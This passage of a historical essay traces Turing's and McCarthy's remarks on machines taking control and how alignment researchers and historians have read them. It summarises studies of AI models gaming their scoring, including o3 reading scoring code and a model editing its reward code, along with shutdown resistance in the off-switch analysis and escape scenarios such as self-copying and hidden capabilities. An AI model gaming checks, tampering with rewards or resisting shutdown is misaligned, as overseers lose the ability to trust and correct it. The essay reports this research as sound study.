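McCarthy's case for control is therefore strongest for machines built the way he recommended, by people who first understood intelligence. Today's leading systems are trained, and their developers only partly understand them, so they are closer to the approach he warned Michie about. In 1973, in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy regretted that he hadn't convinced many others to work on his own approach, though he thought the situation was improving.

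## The early arguments in alignment research, 2000 to 2026

Alignment research began as an organised field in about 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build advanced AI that would be safe. The field soon took up questions that Turing or McCarthy had touched on, such as whether people could switch off a clever machine and what a machine might do to get its reward. Researchers probably did not get these questions from them, because few people could have read what Turing said about danger until long after he said it.

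### When Turing's warnings came into print

*A full listing of Turing's papers*, a bibliography on the website of his biographer Andrew Hodges, gives the printings of each text.

| Text | First printing | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind* article, 1950 | 1950 | 0 |
| '51 Society talk, about 1951 | 1959, in Sara Turing's memoir | about 8 |
| *Intelligent Machinery*, 1948 | 1968 | 20 |
| Lecture to the London Mathematical Society, 1947 | 1986 | 39 |
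| Radio discussion, January 1952 | 1999 | 47 |
| *Can Digital Computers Think?*, May 1951 | 1999 | 48 |

For most of the 1950s, readers had only the *Mind* article, in which Turing dismisses the fear of losing command in a few lines. The founders of AI took the imitation game from that article. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that McCarthy and Shannon called the game a "strong criterion" of thinking, and that Minsky, much later, called it "a joke, sort of". Minsky also advised Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. In his novel, Clarke credits Turing with settling whether HAL could think. The surviving astronaut saves himself by disconnecting HAL. Turing had mentioned this remedy in a broadcast that nobody had yet printed.

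Turing's talk about machines taking control was published in *Alan M. Turing*, his mother's memoir, where few engineers are likely to have looked for it. In her chapter on his radio work, *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012) in the centenary edition, she recalls that he refused to listen to the recording of the May talk with her. Turing's *Collected Works* later omitted both 1951 talks and the 1952 discussion, so a reader could finish its volume on machine intelligence without coming across them.

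McCarthy may well have known about the machine in Turing's *Intelligent Machinery* that learns from pleasure and pain. Donald Michie wrote the introduction when the paper was published for the second time, in 1969, and McCarthy wrote to Michie about the reward button in 1972. But Turing, who had also discussed rewards and punishments in *Mind*, never suggested that a machine might control the person who gives them. That idea seems to be McCarthy's own. He put it in a private letter, so later researchers had little chance of learning it from him.

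### Quotation and influence

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a chapter on the history of the field, describes most work before 2000 as speculative. In the 2000s, researchers began to model AI systems as agents that choose whatever maximises expected value, and to ask what such agents would do. Despite the chapter's title, its account of early ideas quotes only Turing's admission in *Mind* that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and it credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience, divides the credit similarly, quoting Turing on the child machine and saying that Good may have been the first to set out the explosion.

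By March 2012 lukeprog had found Turing's passage about machines taking control and put it in his timeline. He left out the *Mind* article because he thought it was only about whether AI is possible. When a reader asked whether the history was worth the time, lukeprog replied that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but that this had not happened. So he rediscovered Turing's argument after learning it from other people, and learned from the passage only how old it was.

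*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, is the paper most likely to have been influenced by Turing. It begins with his remark about turning off the power, which had been in print for 17 years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later quoted Turing's 1951 warnings in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). But Omohundro had argued in 2008, without relying on Turing's remark, that a chess robot would resist being switched off. The 2016 paper therefore probably took its opening from Turing, but not the problem it studies.

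Writers have credited different people with founding the field. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces alignment to Wiener's 1960 article. *TASRA* cites both of Turing's 1951 talks as warnings, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names Turing, Good and Wiener together. Turing is a better choice for loss of control, but Wiener is the better choice for alignment in the narrow sense, since he asked whether a machine's purpose is the one people want.

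Some articles misstate where Turing said the words they quote. A September 2026 column that Dnews reprinted from the Greek newspaper Kathimerini attributes the passage about machines taking control to his 1948 report. Turing wrote that report for a government laboratory, so the error makes a 1951 talk for a general audience look like an official warning from three years earlier. In the report, he called the fear of mechanical rivals "purely emotional". An article in Prospect names the 1950 paper, then combines sentences from the two 1951 talks as though they came from a single statement made "at the time".

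Gruetzemacher (2026) says in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that Turing mentioned loss of control once, in a piece published after his death. But Turing also raised it in the May broadcast, when he asked whether people could keep the machines in a subservient position.

A more common fault is to cut the quotation short. The timeline, the Greek column and the *Prospect* article all end it at the word "control". So does *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which took it from a 2006 biography. In the rest of the sentence, Turing says machines would take control in the way *Erewhon* describes, which is his only clue about how it would happen. Without it, a reader will probably imagine a revolt.

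### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. The person knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants U to be as high as possible, and it has three options:

- It can act at once. The average value of this is E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

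If the person allows the action exactly when U is above 0, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as much as either other option is worth, because the person keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

Suppose a robot car can drive Bar-Hillel's traveller, who might have cancelled his flight, to the airport. The trip is worth 10 to him if he still wants to fly and −15 if he doesn't. If the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that he wants to go, driving off at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Waiting for his decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In the last column of the table, he gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

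| Robot's confidence that he wants to go | Drive at once | Wait, if he never errs | Wait, if he errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.85 |
| 98% | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.79 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

A robot that is 98 per cent sure will wait for a person's decision only if that person errs no more than about 3 per cent of the time, whereas the less confident robot will tolerate errors up to 39 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a person who never errs. So overconfidence is dangerous here even in a robot that wants only what is good for the person.

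That last assumption matters most. The robot in the game has the right aim and is unsure only of the details, which solves much of the problem of wrong aims before the game starts. A machine whose final goal was to reach the airport would have no reason to consult him. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* repeats one researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee, with the comment "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". It also warns against reading too much into mathematical results of this kind. Some of the models assume that a machine is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training, which is surely false.

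One might try to fix such a machine by assigning a value to being switched off, but Burden et al. describe work by Soares and others on why this is hard. If the value is too low, the machine resists being switched off. If it is too high, the machine tries to make people press the off button. If it is set so that the machine is indifferent, the machine has a reason to gamble. Suppose a safe plan is worth 10 to it and a risky plan is worth 20 or 0 with equal chances, so both average 10. If the machine can get itself switched off when the gamble fails, and counts that as 10, the risky plan's average rises to 15.

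### Switching off real systems

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can turn it off by stopping the program. Suppose the program stops 30 seconds after the order. A model that writes 100 words a second would produce another 3,000 words in that time, which hardly matters if it is drafting an essay but might matter a great deal if it is issuing commands to other computers. The 30 seconds also don't include the time before a person or monitoring program notices that something is wrong, and noticing is the difficulty in Turing's phrase "at strategic moments".

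The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Druzin and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough for a superintelligent system. It might have copied itself to many computers, leaving no central switch. It might run power grids or financial networks that people could not do without. Or it might hide what it could do until it was too late. The first and third possibilities require a very capable machine with a reason to resist, but people could come to depend, as Butler warned, on a machine that had neither great ability nor such a reason.

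Gruetzemacher plans for what to do after an ordinary off switch has failed. For accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that deliberately resists, he proposes escalating measures, since an intelligent opponent will adapt to any fixed response. In the most extreme measure, governments would turn off the power on a much larger scale than Turing suggested, shutting down production as well and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher points out that officials are more likely to use such measures if food, medicine and government would survive them, so preparing for the shutdown makes the threat of it more credible.

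Russell has argued for years that people rely too much on being able to switch machines off. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he complained that they talk as if superintelligent machines would be "too stupid to think of that possibility". IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* cites Turing in support, saying that he raised the idea of switching machines off but "did not put much faith in it". This overstates Turing's position, because he doubted only that a switch would save people's pride and left open whether it would work.

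### The reward button in experiments

McCarthy's machine that controls its designer to get its reward is a case of reward tampering. Researchers distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system only exploits a flaw in how people measure success.

Reward hacking is common. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave several models automatically scored programming and research tasks and published the results as *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. This may be because it could read the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated and submitted that.

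A badly written test is partly to blame, as a programmer of the 1950s would have said. McCarthy's search machine of 1952 would also have found an empty list that passes a careless test for sorting. But o3, unlike that machine, could recognize that the user did not want this sort of cheating, and it said so when METR asked. Understanding the user's intention was clearly not enough to make it act on that intention.

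Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could pass without doing them properly, beginning with flattering a user's political opinions and ending with altering a checklist of its own work. Then they gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

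The rate is very low, and the researchers had designed the training to encourage cheating. The comparison still matters because nobody had rewarded the model for this particular act. The model had generalized from succeeding at small acts of dishonesty. Turing's P-type machine could not have done this, since a reward only made the entries in its table permanent.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how far the effects of learning to cheat spread. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all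 the time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The spread apparently depended a good deal on whether the model was learning that it was a cheat or that cheating was allowed in that setting.

This is close to Turing's 1952 prediction that teaching would have unwanted by-products. He expected temperamental scenes. The experiment's by-products are more worrying, although a one-sentence instruction curbed most of them.

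Neither experiment involves a machine controlling its designer, but an older study described in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* comes closer. People with little time rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned from their ratings. Its summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained invented quotations that the raters believed. Influencing the raters was easier than summarizing well, and the system came to do it through small adjustments in training, not by forming a plan. McCarthy's danger requires a machine that gives up rewards now to control the person who gives them later, and none of these experiments shows that.

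### Looking inside the pupil

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. The January 2025 report illustrates the problem with a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa altogether, or only when its owner is at home. The owner can't tell which, because he sees the dog only when he is at home. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that present AI systems already sometimes use their limited abilities to undermine people's control.

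Interpretability researchers try to reduce the teacher's ignorance by examining a trained network's internal workings to find out what it has learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would score highly, even where users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in unsuitable dishes because it believed these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

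Three of the teams had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and did not find it. This closely resembles the arrangement in Turing's '51 Society talk, where a schoolmaster teaches through a typewriter and only a mechanic may open the machine. The result suggests that the schoolmaster would need the mechanic's access to detect a hidden aim. However, the teams knew that there was something to find, and some of their success came from searching the training data rather than from understanding the network.

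A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be unreliable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. McCarthy had wanted designers to let programs read their own state, but nobody had given this model that ability.

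Researchers can also label some parts of a network with the concepts they represent, but even a label for every part would not be enough to predict what the network will do. Turing, by contrast, reconstructed the whole table of his P-type machine in 1948 and could then say exactly what it would do next.

### Machines that do AI research

Good's intelligence explosion and McCarthy's improvable improving mechanism both depend on machines that design machines. Machines can now do at least part of that work.

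In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tracked how long a task AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year.

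Time horizons have grown rapidly, but they measure only how capable the machines are. The intelligence explosion Good described requires machines to cause most of the improvement in their successors. People still do much of this work, and companies have also been spending more on computers.

Partial automation also speeds up research less than one might expect. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does half of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The project takes 50 days, so research goes twice as fast. If AI does 80 per cent, research goes five times as fast, and a tenfold gain requires 90 per cent. In this simple model, the effect stays modest for a long time and then rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear. Someone who saw only the early gains could easily conclude that little would change.

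*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) quotes Turing's prediction that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and argues that letting machines improve machines in a loop at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards. It also predicts that rivalry will make governments reckless, and that officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10 per cent rather than fall behind. McCarthy had assumed in 1973 that everybody would want to keep AI controllable, because an uncontrollable one would give nobody an advantage. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that shortly after GPT-4 was launched, the creators of ChaosGPT deliberately misaligned the program.

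### Whether a takeover is likely

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the most useful opposing case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but they see it as a tool that people can keep under control. They also expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models do.

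They argue in part that test results are a poor guide to how useful AI will be in practice. A model can do well on a bar exam, they argue, without being able to do a lawyer's job, because much of that job is hard to test. McCarthy made a related point in 1952, when he confined his search machine to problems that come with a test and conceded that not every worthwhile problem has one. If AI improves mainly where a test exists, it could become superhuman at mathematics and programming while remaining a mediocre judge of which laws to pass or whom to trust. Controlling a society probably depends more on that kind of judgment than on mathematics or programming.

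This gap is a good reason to doubt that machines would automatically take control once they outstripped humans, as Turing expected. It is a weaker reason for calm, because a machine can do great damage with testable skills alone, such as breaking into computers, which has a very clear test of success.

The argument about slow organisations is stronger against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one, because a hospital that takes ten years to hand its decisions to machines has still handed them over. The January 2025 report notes that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like, and that people often accept automated recommendations complacently. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same process in a whole society, which comes to depend on systems that gradually acquire effective control. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow change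 gives institutions time to notice this and respond. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well institutions work, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that subject.

The two sides' policy advice overlaps. Narayanan and Kapoor base theirs on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Gruetzemacher, who is far more worried about machines escaping control, also recommends resilience, because it requires neither a pause in development nor a solution to alignment.

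In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that experts agreed existing systems were not capable enough to create a meaningful risk of active loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had since become better at planning and at undermining oversight, and that opinion on the likelihood of losing control still varied greatly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that leading experts consider the risk of a takeover substantial because there is no widely accepted way to align and control advanced systems.

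A few researchers would not mind machines taking control. The January 2025 report quotes one founder of modern machine learning as saying that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In 1948, Turing thought that everyone who admitted a rival to humanity was possible agreed that it would be very disagreeable.

Most of this debate concerns active loss of control. The January 2025 report notes that passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance, has received particularly little study. Turing pointed to this passive kind when he mentioned *Erewhon*, in the half of his sentence that people usually leave out.

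## How historians have read these texts since 1983

Historians mostly agree on what Turing said in 1951, but not on whether he meant it. They have read his remarks about machines taking control as a pure scientist's irresponsibility, comedy, mockery of people who feared computers, and political satire. Writers on AI safety usually read them as a warning. McCarthy's remarks about control have attracted far less attention.

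### Shelley and Frankenstein

In his 1983 biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, the mathematician Andrew Hodges compared Turing to Percy Bysshe Shelley, the radical poet whom Oxford expelled over a pamphlet on atheism. He took the comparison from Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who had argued with Turing on the radio. In December 1954, six months after Turing died, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that her son had been childlike, unconventional and "a sort of scientific Shelley". Hodges thought the description apt, although he believed that scientific institutions and an English sense of humour had muted Turing's Shelley-like qualities.

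Hodges also saw "a Frankenstein" in Turing, by which he meant "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". He had in mind a remark by Lyn Newman, Max Newman's wife, who pictured Turing as an alchemist from the days before science became respectable. In 1952, while Turing was still alive, Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had attended the 1949 seminar on minds and machines, had already complained of the "Frankenstein nature" of the machine-mind.

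These are judgements of Turing's character more than readings of his talks, and the Frankenstein comparison fits the talks badly. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein makes his creature without thinking about the consequences and then abandons it. Turing asked his listeners to consider the consequences of building intelligent machines. Gonçalves, defending Turing, points out that he also planned to educate his machine patiently.

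Turing is harder to defend if irresponsibility means seeing a danger and carrying on anyway. He expected machines to take control at some stage, proposed no precautions and hoped the research would continue. But he thought the danger remote and the computers of 1951 far too small, so carrying on was hardly reckless.

Hodges describes a more cheerful Turing in *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page on his website, The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. He writes that Turing knew he was contradicting common beliefs about human uniqueness and "happily called himself 'a heretic'". According to Hodges, Turing's thesis logically implies that machines would surpass human abilities as well as match them. He doesn't discuss there what such machines might do to people.

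*Level-headed* (2007), a short article by the American computer scientist Drew McDermott, mostly argues that human-level intelligence is not a well-defined goal. In it, McDermott also reverses the Frankenstein comparison, remarking that Turing "was his own Mary Shelley". Shelley wrote the frightening story but did not make the creature, whereas Turing did a bit of both. The remark fits the '51 Society talk rather well, since most of the talk explains how to build and teach a machine, and the last few sentences describe machines taking control. Gonçalves objects that Turing's remarks have little of the despair one expects in a dystopia. He is right about the tone, but people can warn of something without despairing over it.

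### Comic strips and gentle mockery

In his introduction to the '51 Society talk in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland called its ending a vision of the future that was "now hackneyed". He found a similar vision in the May broadcast and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff."

Gonçalves reads Copeland as suggesting that Turing's remarks were childish comedy. But Copeland may only have meant that the forecast was far-fetched, which would be a judgement about machines rather than Turing's intentions. Copeland was writing in 2004, when a takeover by computers was easier to dismiss than it is now. Progress since then makes the forecast look more plausible, but it doesn't show whether Turing was serious, because a person can make an accurate prediction as a joke.

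The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in *Mocking AI Panic* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2015) that Turing was making fun of people who feared computers. Her best evidence is that such fear was common at the time. Newspapers in the 1940s predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Even W. Grey Walter, who built robot tortoises, said in 1948 that there was "something sinister" about the new machines.

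Proudfoot developed the argument in *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog. She writes that when a pilot model of Turing's ACE went on public display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". She thinks Turing mocked the optimists too, when he told The Times that another machine would best appreciate a machine's sonnet. She reads his citation of *Erewhon* as a signal that he was being ironic about the danger.

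Proudfoot applies this signal to Turing's remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us. But Turing made that remark in the May broadcast and cited Butler's *Erewhon* in the '51 Society talk, so the broadcast's listeners did not hear the reference.

Turing may not have meant his citation of *Erewhon* as a joke. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the book, and she thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. His friend Nicholas Furbank published a study of the book's author, Samuel Butler, in 1948, the year he and Turing met. The study treats Butler's ideas about life and mechanism as real philosophy, so Turing could have learned from Furbank that the book was more than a joke.

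In her 2015 article, Proudfoot also misapplies a quotation. She writes that Turing thought we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled" if runaway AI came. Turing said this about machines that people had managed to keep subservient. His only comment on runaway machines was to ask where we should be then, which is not obviously a joke. The 2018 post gives the context correctly, though it describes the machines as "hostile", a word Turing didn't use.

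Proudfoot saw "a serious edge" to Turing's humour. She thought he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race, and wrote that he "chillingly" declined to offer any comfort. She is therefore closer to the people who read him literally than her title suggests.

By 2018, though, she was using Turing to reassure her readers. She quoted him calling the prospect "remote" but left out "but not astronomically remote", which she had included three years earlier. She also relied on his 1952 estimate that no machine would pass his test for at least 100 years, and said progress since then gave no reason to doubt it. *Passed the Turing Test* concluded in 2024 that machines could pass, 28 years before the earliest date Turing's estimate allows. This weakens her reassurance, but her account of Turing's tone doesn't depend on it.

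The argument in Turing's '51 Society talk is so weak that a listener who knew he was one of the best logicians of the century could reasonably have taken it for a parody. This is another reason to read it as mockery. But he was finishing a talk for a general audience, and people often argue loosely in such talks about things they believe.

### A satire on the masters

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks Proudfoot left open why Turing would have welcomed a humiliation for the human race, and whether the whole race was really his target. In 2023 Gonçalves argued that Turing's remarks were a utopian satire on chauvinists of every sort, especially intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power.

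In *The Government Machine* (2003), a history of computing and the British state, the historian Jon Agar noted that Turing blurred the distinction between people who give orders and people who follow them. Agar argued that this blurring made the computer a threat to the generalist "masters" who ran the government.

Gonçalves builds on Turing's warning in the 1947 lecture that the ACE's masters might refuse to let it replace them. He reads Sir Charles Darwin's assurance that machines would imitate only the automatic part of the brain as also dividing up jobs, so that machines could take over routine work but not the work of thinkers. Women did much of the routine work, and Turing spoke in the lecture of replacing the "girls" who read values off curves and punched them on cards. He refused to exempt the thinkers, some of whom were probably in the audience.

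Gonçalves argues that Turing used irony to protect himself instead of saying outright that intellectuals were clinging to power. Gonçalves borrows this explanation from the literary scholar John V. Price, who argued that the philosopher David Hume used irony to express views about religion that his contemporaries would not otherwise have tolerated. Turing held unpopular views about man's place in nature, and he often answered his critics by imitating the way they talked.

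The utopian part of the thesis is about what happens after the masters have gone. Turing's child machines would each learn from their own experience, and Gonçalves supposes that individuals would own and teach them, rather than governments or large companies. Max Newman recalled Turing imagining proud owners telling each other that "my machine" had said such a funny thing that morning. Gonçalves thinks machines like these would help distribute power. In *Passed the Turing Test*, he adds that Turing thought automation should affect everyone equally instead of displacing only the lower classes of workers.

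This reading explains why Turing keeps mentioning intellectuals when he discusses opposition to intelligent machines, which the other readings mostly don't address. He would not have needed to mention them so often if he had only wanted to warn or tease the public.

The evidence for the utopia is weaker. Newman's anecdote is about doting owners and doesn't mention power. Gonçalves also cites Turing's statement in *Mind* that certain possibilities belonged to the near future "rather than Utopian dreams", and takes it as a sign of how Turing saw the whole project. In the article, however, Turing was making a technical forecast about self-modifying programs.

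Two parts of the '51 Society talk are hard to reconcile with Gonçalves's reading. First, Turing said that intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs. Perhaps he was teasing them, but taken at face value this contradicts the idea that he expected machines to turn intellectuals into ordinary people. Second, the talk ends with the machines in control, which would take power from the intellectuals without giving it to anyone else. A satirist might well end with such an exaggeration without meaning it as a picture of the society he wanted.

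### Taking Turing at his word

People who read Turing literally seldom argue for that reading. They quote his sentence about machines taking control, as many alignment writers do, and assume he expected it to happen.

In *Only Human* (2018), a review of the collection *The Turing Guide*, the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reports Turing's view that "we should expect the machines to take control". He treats it as a possible reason not to call Turing a hero, since Turing may have hastened the day when machines make humans irrelevant. He calls Turing "ominously an augur of the end of human dominance" and finds his thoughts on machine intelligence prophetic. Copeland, the driving force behind *The Turing Guide*, had called the same prediction comic-strip stuff.

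The case for the literal reading is stronger than its supporters have made it. In the May broadcast, Turing called the prospect a "new danger" that "can give us anxiety", and offered his listeners no comfort. Apart from the remark about the pig, none of this is especially funny. One argument against the literal reading is that people who give a warning usually want somebody to act, and Turing asked for almost nothing.

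### Testing the readings on the same evidence

Gonçalves says that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. If so, the endings of the two 1951 talks reflected a view he had held for years. The table shows whom each text is about.

| Text | What Turing says of intellectuals | What he says of people in general | The danger or loss he mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, 1947 | the "masters" may refuse to let machines take their jobs | nothing about machines surpassing them | the masters' resistance, "a very real danger" |
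| Report, 1948 | they "have more to lose" | mankind may have rivals in intellectual power | a rival would be "very disagreeable" |
| The Times, 1949 | nothing | machines may compete in any field of the human intellect | none |
| *Mind*, 1950 | they value thinking more than others do | Man may lose his "commanding position" | the loss of command, as part of an objection he dismisses |
| Broadcast, May 1951 | nothing | they may be superseded, or humbled "as a species" | "danger and humiliation" |
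| '51 Society talk, about 1951 | they fear for their jobs, probably wrongly | machines will "outstrip our feeble powers" | the machines take control |

The table seems to contain two arguments. One is about people who resist intelligent machines because they have a position to lose, and the other is about machines surpassing mankind. The 1947 passage contains only the first, and the passage in the May 1951 broadcast contains only the second. The 1948 report, the *Mind* article and the '51 Society talk contain both. Turing also used the word "danger" differently in the two arguments. In 1947 he applied it to the masters who might obstruct the machines, and in May 1951 to the machines themselves.

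Reading Turing's remarks as a satire on one class doesn't account for the May broadcast. Turing included himself and all his listeners when he said "we" and "as a species", and being superseded by a pig would affect everyone, not just the educated classes. Even the 1948 report supports Gonçalves less than it seems to, because Turing wrote there that the unwillingness to admit rivals was as common among other people as among intellectuals.

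Gonçalves can reply that his chauvinists include people who think their own species superior. In *Mind*, Turing made fun of several kinds of prejudice, including that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves describes Turing's vision as partly "a warning against our anthropocentrism", the habit of putting human beings at the centre of everything. This reading fits the broadcast much better. But if the target is everybody's pride in being human, the satire is no longer particularly about intellectuals guarding their power.

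Recollections by Turing's friends make it hard to sort his remarks into jokes and serious statements. Denis Williams, a mathematician who had known him at King's College, Cambridge, wrote that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing enjoyed working out absurd projects, such as faking prehistoric cave paintings, in mock-serious detail. Williams also thought Turing had complete intellectual integrity and needed everything to ring true.

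Robin Gandy, Turing's former student and close friend, remembered him reading parts of the *Mind* article aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gonçalves quotes this along with Gandy's view that Turing wrote the article quickly and as "propaganda", to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. The giggling doesn't show that Turing disbelieved the article, and Gandy plainly thought that Turing believed it.

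If the article was propaganda, its contrast with the May broadcast also matters. Someone trying to win support for thinking machines has good reason to make light of the fear that they will supersede us. Turing did that in *Mind*, but seven months later he told a radio audience that the prospect could give them anxiety. Admitting this didn't help his cause, which is some reason to think he was sincere.

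Two letters show how Turing wrote when he had no public audience to provoke. He sent one of them in about June 1951, a few weeks after the broadcast, to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer who was studying how computers relate to Turing machines. Gonçalves, who published the letter, quotes him as saying that nobody would ever make a man by imitating neurons on a computer, and that the result would "just be another species of the thinking genus". Even in private, then, he evidently thought of machines as a species. But he also told Worsley that the job would probably need immensely more storage than existed, possibly more than people would ever have, and that people might never find the right program. He doesn't mention danger in the passage.

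Turing wrote the other letter to his friend Norman Routledge in about February 1952, when he was facing prosecution for homosexual acts. After mentioning the radio discussion with Jefferson, he said he was afraid that some people might in future use this syllogism: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." The syllogism is a good joke, but he was clearly frightened when he wrote it, which shows that a funny remark by Turing can express a real fear.

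Turing seems to have seriously believed that machines could become intelligent and surpass people, and to have enjoyed upsetting those who thought this impossible. He was probably at least half serious about the danger. The evidence that he was serious is weakest for his claim that machines would take control, because he made it in one sentence, gave a poor argument for it and linked it to a comic novel. Alignment writers quote that sentence more than any other, although the May broadcast would support their case better.

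### McCarthy and the historians

Historians have had no comparable dispute about McCarthy. Accounts of his career, often by colleagues, concentrate on Lisp, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once) and his attempts to express common sense in logic. None of the historians who have argued over Turing's irony seems to treat McCarthy as a precursor of the misalignment argument. Gonçalves discusses him mainly for how he read Turing's test.

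This is partly because historians of Turing can work from a famous article and two talks for the public, while McCarthy's warning about the reward button is one of eleven points in a private letter. Much of what else he wrote about control is in memoranda and drafts. He was also optimistic about control, and people looking for early warnings don't usually include optimistic writing.

McCarthy's intentions are easier to establish than Turing's, at least in the 1972 letter, where he was briefing a colleague and had little reason to be ironic. *The Robot and the Baby* is comic and would be a riskier source on its own, but its rule about asking machines for advice is nearly the same as the one in the letter.

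In slides dated 23 March 2004, McCarthy wrote that Turing was "probably first", in 1947, to aim at human-level AI, and that all the early workers in the field had the same goal. He credited Turing with an ambition, not a warning. He also predicted in the slides that we or our descendants will have "smart robot servants". Turing had asked in his 1947 lecture whether people must always treat machines as slaves.

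### The case against looking for precursors

Some historians think nobody should read old texts for anticipations of later ideas. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made the best-known case for this view in his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. He used the word prolepsis for the mistake of describing an action by its later importance, as if that had been the point of doing it. One of his examples is the claim that the poet Petrarch opened the Renaissance by climbing Mont Ventoux in 1336. A historian may have good reasons to see the climb that way, but Petrarch can't have climbed the mountain intending to open the Renaissance.

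Skinner also proposed a test for claims about what a writer meant. A claim fails if the writer could never have been brought to accept it as a correct description of his meaning. Some claims about Turing and McCarthy pass this test and others fail.

- *Turing said that machines might take control.* He would have to accept this, although he might add that he had been joking.
- *Turing warned about misaligned AI.* He would probably have asked what this meant. Once somebody had explained, he could fairly have answered that he hadn't discussed the machines' aims when he said they would take control.
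- *Turing described reward tampering.* He gave the schoolmaster his two keys, but the thought that a pupil might manipulate the schoolmaster comes from modern readers, so this is prolepsis.
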